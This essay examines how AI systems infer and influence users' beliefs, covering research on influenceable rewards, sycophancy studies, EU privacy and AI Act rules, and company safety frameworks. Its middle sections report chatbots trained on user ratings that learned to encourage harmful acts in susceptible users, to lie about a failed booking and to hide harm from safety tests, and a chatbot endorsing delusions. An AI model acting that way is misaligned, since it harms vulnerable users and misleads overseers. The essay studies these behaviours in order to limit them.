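*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system should do when it can change the values by which people judge it. In the main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea now, so the first step is worth −100 to him. Once he has changed, he likes being shown conspiracy theories, and each further step is worth 100 to him.

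Recommender systems often count a person's reaction at each moment, which amounts to maximising

Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t)

where θt stands for Bob's state of mind at time t, s_t for the situation and a_t for what the system does. Over three steps, influencing Bob scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected at the start.

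One remedy is to judge every step by Bob's initial values, but this protects him only if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the company measures his values, then by this standard the system should keep him one, even if he later begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there while he is miserable.

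Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, because the system would consider only the −100. But it wouldn't prevent clickbait, which gets attention immediately and damages a user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each can encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. One cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of a person would find the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Under that rule, the system couldn't act at all in Bob's case.

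We can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. Suppose the system instead introduces Bob to a church, which he hates at first but is grateful for ever after. His brother may think he has joined a cult, even if his congregation thinks he has found the truth.

### Learning whom to flatter

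Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such incentives change how language models behave. They took small safety-trained models, mainly Llama 3 8B, and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them.

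Even when only 2% of users rated replies this way, the model learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart because background notes implied that the first was gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the second was independent. The result also held when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible. The model needed only a clue about which users would reward bad advice, not a detailed understanding of anyone.

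In another scenario, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the failure led to bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. After the researchers used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

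Other precautions also gave false reassurance. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. The manipulative models often scored no differently from the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which is unsurprising if a model misbehaves with only one user in fifty.

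The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiments show what this kind of training can produce, not how often companies produce it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites some evidence from real conversations, a study by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs in the short term while giving everyday advice.

### Flattery and delusion in real conversations

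*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs of lost independence. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An automated system rated how far each conversation could distort the user's view of reality, lead them to hand over moral judgements, or lead them to act in ways that didn't reflect their values.

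Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. Problems were more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health.

In some conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or users' claims to a grand spiritual identity, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. Users came back for the next message without having written any of their own. Some who had sent Claude's messages later regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs.

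These ratings measure what a conversation could do, because a transcript seldom shows what someone believed beforehand or did afterwards. A man who tells Claude that he is a prophet may have believed it for years. But Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted, and then acted on, conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This supports an assumption behind Williams and colleagues' experiments, that some users reward replies that are bad for them. Such cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users submitted as feedback. The researchers don't know why, though the kinds of people who submit feedback may have changed.

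Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured flattery more directly. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, the company identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model checked whether Claude had been frank, given praise in proportion and held its position under pressure. It found excessive agreement or praise in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

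The figure for spirituality is the hardest to interpret. If Joan writes that she feels her husband's presence in the kitchen, a reply that doesn't challenge her could be flattery or tact. Anthropic's staff checked some of the automated ratings by hand, but people would probably disagree about how to rate that reply too.

Flattery doesn't require much of a model of the user. Someone who describes an argument with his wife usually makes it obvious whose side he wants the chatbot to take, and if it takes the other side, he can complain. So a company could delete every stored user profile and still have a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear.

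### Why a vicar needs to know Joan

Modelling a person better can also make a system less likely to flatter them. Anthropic gave newer models the openings of real conversations in which earlier models had been too agreeable. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 did. In one conversation, a person asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Its answer was more honest and used more of what the person had said. This is only one example, and Anthropic can't say how much of the overall improvement came from training aimed at reducing flattery.

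People whose job is to help others need such models too. A maths teacher has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood to correct it. Carroll and colleagues, in their work on the four criteria, note that an automated tutor is useful because it has an incentive to change what pupils believe. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient is fasting for Ramadan may tell him to take his tablets with lunch. A chatbot that knew nothing about Joan might suggest that she ask her husband for a lift.

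Suppose that Joan's vicar also mentions her husband's favourite hymn, hoping to persuade her to join a lunch club. He knows as much about her as the chatbot does and is also trying to influence her. But he could tell her why he brought up the hymn and still have as good a chance of persuading her. She can consider whether she would like the company, and she can refuse. If she tried the club and hated it, he would stop asking, whereas the chatbot's training rewarded long conversations whether or not they were good for the user.

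These differences matter more than how much either of them knows about Joan. But they can disappear: a vicar whose bishop judges him by attendance has an incentive similar to the chatbot's, and a chatbot could openly encourage Joan to call her daughter and go to bed.

Consent also matters. If Joan asks an app to nag her into practising her alto part, she has chosen the influence, even if she finds it annoying at the time. Her approval afterwards is weaker evidence of consent than her request, because the influence may have produced that approval, as it did with Bob.

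People can know all the facts of a case and still disagree about whether it is manipulation. Making people opt out of organ donation instead of opting in greatly increases the number of donors, largely because people tend to keep the default. That may save lives, but it works by inertia rather than by argument. Another disputed case is someone who keeps a friend from taking a flight by telling him about real, recent plane crashes.

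Giving up one's own judgement is harder still to assess. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The researchers don't assume that deference is harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose it. A monk who takes a vow of obedience also lets someone else decide how he spends his day, and he may see the vow as the fullest expression of his values. A user who hands her decisions to a chatbot might describe it the same way, and researchers couldn't tell from a log of her obedience whether she was right.

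## What limits can be set on inferring and using people's beliefs?

If regulators can't tell from a log whether someone freely chose to let a chatbot make her decisions, they will struggle to ban only the cases in which she didn't choose freely. But a limit can apply before anyone has influenced her. In Joan's case, it could apply when an app collects her attendance log, when a system infers from the log that she is a Christian, or when a chatbot uses that inference to keep her talking.

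A limit at only one of these points leaves gaps. If the app stopped collecting the log, Joan might still tell the chatbot about choir practice. A ban on inferring her religion wouldn't affect the operator of the church app, who knows only that Saturday messages work. If the law restricted only influence, a company could still keep a file on her faith, and hackers could steal it.

European Union law has rules at all three points. Suppose that Joan lives in Ireland, so that they protect her.

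### Data that give a belief away

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from processing data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Another exception lets religious bodies keep data about their own members, provided they don't pass the data on without consent. A parish can therefore keep a list of its choir members but can't sell it to a chatbot company without their consent.

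A location log can reveal someone's religion without ever mentioning it. The EU's Court of Justice considered whether data that reveal such traits indirectly count as sensitive in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that a Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and that the authorities published the declarations online. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data likely to disclose sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing sensitive data. According to the law firm Wiggin, it rejected a narrower reading partly because that would have treated some kinds of sensitive data differently from others.

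Another firm's summary, Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, applies the ruling to any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, including religious beliefs. That almost certainly covers a record of 150 Sunday visits to a church. It's less clear whether the ruling covers a record of buying fish every Friday, since that habit makes someone only slightly more likely to be Catholic. If a slight clue is enough, most behavioural data could qualify, since Kosinski and colleagues' program predicted religion from Likes for bands and brands.

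In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. So a company that wrongly labelled Joan a Muslim couldn't defend itself by saying the label was wrong.

The EU's Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data, and a separate EU regulation sets a similar limit on political advertising online. But a chatbot that mentions Joan's faith to keep her talking isn't obviously showing her an advertisement.

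The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) lets more companies process special-category data, such as records of people's religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A company can't easily check whether its system treats Muslims worse than Christians without knowing who is Muslim. The safeguards matter because the same records could be used to target people.

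### A ban on reading religion from faces

The EU's AI Act bans companies and public bodies from using biometric categorisation systems, which sort people by their physical or behavioural characteristics, to infer an individual's religious or philosophical beliefs. For example, a shop could not use a camera system that guessed customers' religions from their faces.

The ban doesn't cover Joan's location log, playlists or messages, because they aren't biometric data. A system could infer her religion much more accurately from those than from her face, and only the GDPR would restrict that. The ban also exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and some police work. It covers the categorisation of individuals but not of groups, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*.

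Even for biometric data, the EU AI Act's ban applies only if five conditions all hold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* raises the problem of systems designed to produce similar outcomes without making an explicit inference. Suppose a shop's cameras sort customers into "segment 12" and "segment 13", and nearly everyone in segment 12 is Muslim. The system never outputs a religion, but the shop can still send the two segments different offers.

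### When is influence illegal?

The AI Act also bans some forms of manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the main ban into four conditions, all of which must hold. Here is how they might apply to the chatbot that kept Joan up by mentioning God and her husband's favourite hymn:

| Condition | Joan's chatbot |
|---|---|
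| Someone puts the system on the market, into service or to use | Yes |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, because it learned to use her faith to prolong conversations |
| It substantially impairs her ability to make an informed decision, and she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have | Unclear, because she might have stayed up anyway |
| This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely after one late night, possible after months of them |

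The guidelines cover manipulation even if nobody intended it. They include systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback, and cite Carroll and colleagues' work on defining manipulation. This description fits the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments that learned to encourage vulnerable users. But the European Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company took appropriate precautions. A company could therefore argue that it had rewarded only long conversations and that any manipulation was incidental.

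A notice explaining how the chatbot works wouldn't necessarily make it legal, because the ban also covers techniques that people know about but can't resist. True statements may also fall under the ban, since the guidelines suggest interpreting it with the help of consumer law, which can treat accurate information as misleading if a company presents it in a distorting way. MindGames persuaders who won by disclosing only convenient facts did something similar.

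The AI Act separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Joan's age might count, but it's less obvious that being widowed and lonely would. The Act's preamble includes religious minorities among the people whose situation may make them more vulnerable. If Joan's church is Anglican, she belongs to a religious minority in Ireland, but that isn't why she is easy to keep awake.

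Both bans depend on harm. If a chatbot used deceptive arguments to talk Joan out of her faith, and she stopped going to church but her health, friendships and finances didn't suffer, she might have no case. According to the guidelines, manipulation can distort how people form beliefs, but a changed belief isn't in itself one of the harms to health or finances that the Act emphasises. A court could decide that losing her faith this way was a serious psychological harm, but it would then have to judge the value of faith.

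The Act also allows lawful psychological treatment and ordinary advertising. The Commission argues that the bans should be read narrowly because breaking them carries the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding.

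### Enforcement has only just begun

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) was completed in May, so it could draw on little practical experience.

For that review, the Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. It selected about 30% for closer analysis, and around two-thirds of those either fell under the bans or were similar enough to need checking. The incidents came mostly from press reports, which often cover deepfakes and scams but rarely cover cases such as a chatbot keeping a widow up late.

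The European Commission decided to keep monitoring AI companions, mental-support chatbots and addictive design, but it believed existing bans already covered the most harmful cases. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the amendments that followed instead addressed child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented, with two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026.

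Companies now have some duties that apply even without proof that an individual user was harmed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that chatbots must identify themselves as automated, and that companies with the most advanced general-purpose models must address the risk of harmful manipulation. The EU's AI Office can request documents from these companies, test their models and fine them. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* adds that people can report suspected breaches through new complaint and whistleblowing tools. But people are unlikely to complain if they don't know that a chatbot is influencing them.

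### An absolute right to think

Human-rights law offers stronger protection than any of these rules. Under Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may sometimes restrict how people practise their religion, for example to protect public safety. But no emergency justifies interfering with their beliefs, which lawyers say belong to the *forum internum*, or inner forum. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, added in its General Comment No. 22 (1993) that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts or religion.

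In a 2021 report on freedom of thought, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that the right protects people from having to reveal their thoughts, from punishment for them and from impermissible attempts to alter them. The first protection is hard to apply to inference, because it is unclear whether a system that works out Joan's beliefs from her location log has made her reveal them.

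One argument for treating inference as a violation of the right to keep beliefs private is that the right protects people from interrogation so that they can think without fear, and a reliable inference would make interrogation unnecessary. The European Court of Human Rights moved some way towards this view in *Alexandridis v. Greece* (2008). A lawyer taking his oath of office had to disclose that he wasn't an Orthodox Christian to avoid swearing a religious oath. The court found a violation and held that a state may not oblige people to act in ways that would let others infer their beliefs.

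But Greece had forced the lawyer to act, and nobody forces Joan to go to church. And if every inference about someone's beliefs violated an absolute right, no purpose could justify one. Her vicar would violate it by guessing that she is losing her faith, and so would a doctor who guesses that a patient is fasting for Ramadan. Treating inference as a matter of privacy avoids this problem because courts can then weigh the purpose of an inference against the intrusion, but a government can usually come up with a purpose.

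People also disagree about whether a wrong inference violates freedom of thought. If a system wrongly concludes that Joan is an atheist, it hasn't revealed any of her thoughts, so on a strict view it hasn't violated her inner freedom. The human-rights lawyer Susie Alegre argues for a broader right that includes not being penalised for one's thoughts, and a penalty can be just as harsh when the authorities are mistaken. Under EU refugee law, someone can already qualify for protection if she faces persecution for a religion her persecutors wrongly believe she holds.

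The absolute right therefore seems easiest to apply to forced disclosure, punishment and coercive attempts to change someone's mind. It gives less guidance about a company that quietly infers a customer's religion and sends her a different newsletter. Human-rights treaties also bind states directly, but they bind companies mostly through the laws that states pass.

### What AI companies test for

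Some AI companies set their own limits. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds for its models. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. That November, Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro and placed it below the threshold. The model was more effective at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models.

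Google DeepMind researchers tested for this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) by having 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India discuss public policy, finance or health with an AI model. The model could manipulate when instructed to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. But results differed between topics and countries, and using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make the model more successful. A company could therefore misjudge how much its model influences people if it only counted such tactics in transcripts, and it couldn't assume that results from finance applied to health.

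OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion as a separate category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, in 2023, had tracked it alongside dangers such as biological weapons. The framework now concentrates on capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with immediate or irreversible effects. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

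The experiments on persuasion give OpenAI's decision some support. Most of the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study faded within ten months, so it was neither immediately catastrophic nor irreversible. But a standard for sudden disasters will miss harm that builds slowly across millions of conversations. Investigations of misuse also start after a model is in use, while a threshold can delay its release. OpenAI still has to address harmful manipulation in the EU, where the duty on companies with the most advanced models doesn't depend on how they organise their own frameworks.

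Much like the AI Act, Anthropic's usage policy prohibits customers from using Claude to build products that impair people's decisions through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or biometric systems that infer religious beliefs. The company can cut off customers who break these rules, but the rules don't control what the model does in an ordinary conversation. For example, Anthropic found excessive agreement in many conversations about spirituality, which didn't require a customer to break any rule.

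None of these tests or policies sets a general limit on inferring beliefs. A model can stay below every manipulation threshold and still be very good at working out that Joan is religious.

### Asking instead of guessing

Designers can also limit how a system learns about people's beliefs and what it does with them. For example, it could ask Joan what church means to her instead of inferring it from her movements.

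There is some evidence that asking people directly works. Conversation helped people understand one another, but imagining the other's perspective didn't, and social media users tended to prefer feeds based on an interview about what they wanted. Asking also lets Joan refuse to answer, which she can't do if the system infers her beliefs without telling her.

But her answers are new data, often more sensitive than the log they replace. She might tell the chatbot that she promised her husband she would keep going, which her location could not have revealed. Asking her gives her some control over what the company collects, but it doesn't limit what the company can do with her answers. Rewarding a chatbot for long conversations would also encourage it to ask such questions.

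### Staying unsure

A system that infers beliefs could keep several explanations open. MindZero's helper was more useful when it did this, though only with household chores.

Suppose a chatbot gives a probability of 0.8 to Joan's believing in God and 0.2 to her having secretly stopped. If it offers a religious consolation, the benefit to her is 2 if she believes, and the harm is 6 if she doesn't. A chatbot that treats the likelier explanation as certain expects a benefit of 2. One that keeps both open expects only

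0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4

The chatbot could do better by first asking Joan whether she believes, and offering the consolation only if she says she does. If she answers honestly, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, minus however much the question bothers her. So unless the question is very unwelcome, a chatbot meant to benefit Joan has a reason to ask.

This calculation protects her only because the numbers measure what is good for her. If they measured minutes of conversation, the chatbot would use the same uncertainty to avoid remarks that might make her leave. Keeping several hypotheses open reduces mistaken inferences, but whoever sets the reward still decides what purpose the inferences serve.

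### Letting Joan correct her file

The GDPR gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them and to have inaccurate data corrected. People can use this right to catch errors in inferred beliefs that no automated check would find. Some participants in Zhao and colleagues' study, for example, spotted misleading statements about themselves.

People are less reliable judges of errors that flatter them. Joan might let "loyal to her husband's memory" stand because it sounds better than "goes out of habit". The company might also argue that its inference is an opinion rather than a fact she can correct. She can't use the right unless she knows the profile exists, and a program that compresses her behaviour into 100 numbers may not produce any statement about her religion for her to check.

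Correcting her file can also make Joan easier to influence, because the company could use the information she supplies to sell her something. Donation appeals based on the wrong person's profile raised less than generic ones, so errors may give people some accidental protection. Joan needs to be able to delete an inference as well as correct it, and to forbid particular uses of it.

### Keeping the file away from the sales pitch

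A company could give a chatbot access to its notes about Joan when she wants help, but not when the chatbot is trying to persuade her. It could then use notes about her faith to avoid suggesting a lunch during Lent, for example, but not to recommend a subscription.

None of the persuasion experiments tested this separation directly, but some compared persuaders with and without information about their targets. In MindGames, o3 did far better against the bot when it could see the bot's knowledge and values, so withholding that information could matter a great deal when a persuader has to choose what to leave out. Personalisation added very little in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, so withholding personal data would have made little difference there. Separation might do more to stop a company from using profiles to choose whom to approach.

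This limit would be harder to enforce in conversation. Joan may mention her husband while asking about the subscription, and the chatbot can use that without opening any file. The company would also have to decide when persuasion begins. If Joan asks whether she should go back to church, the chatbot needs to know something about her to be much help, but if it knows everything, it may be able to steer her either way.

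Separating memory from persuasion would therefore need to be combined with limits on the persuasion itself. One limit is to tell a model to use only accurate arguments, though GPT-4o could still mislead people with selected facts. Another is to stop rewarding the system for the outcome the company wants. A chatbot that wasn't rewarded for keeping Joan awake would have less reason to mention the hymn, even if it remembered every word.
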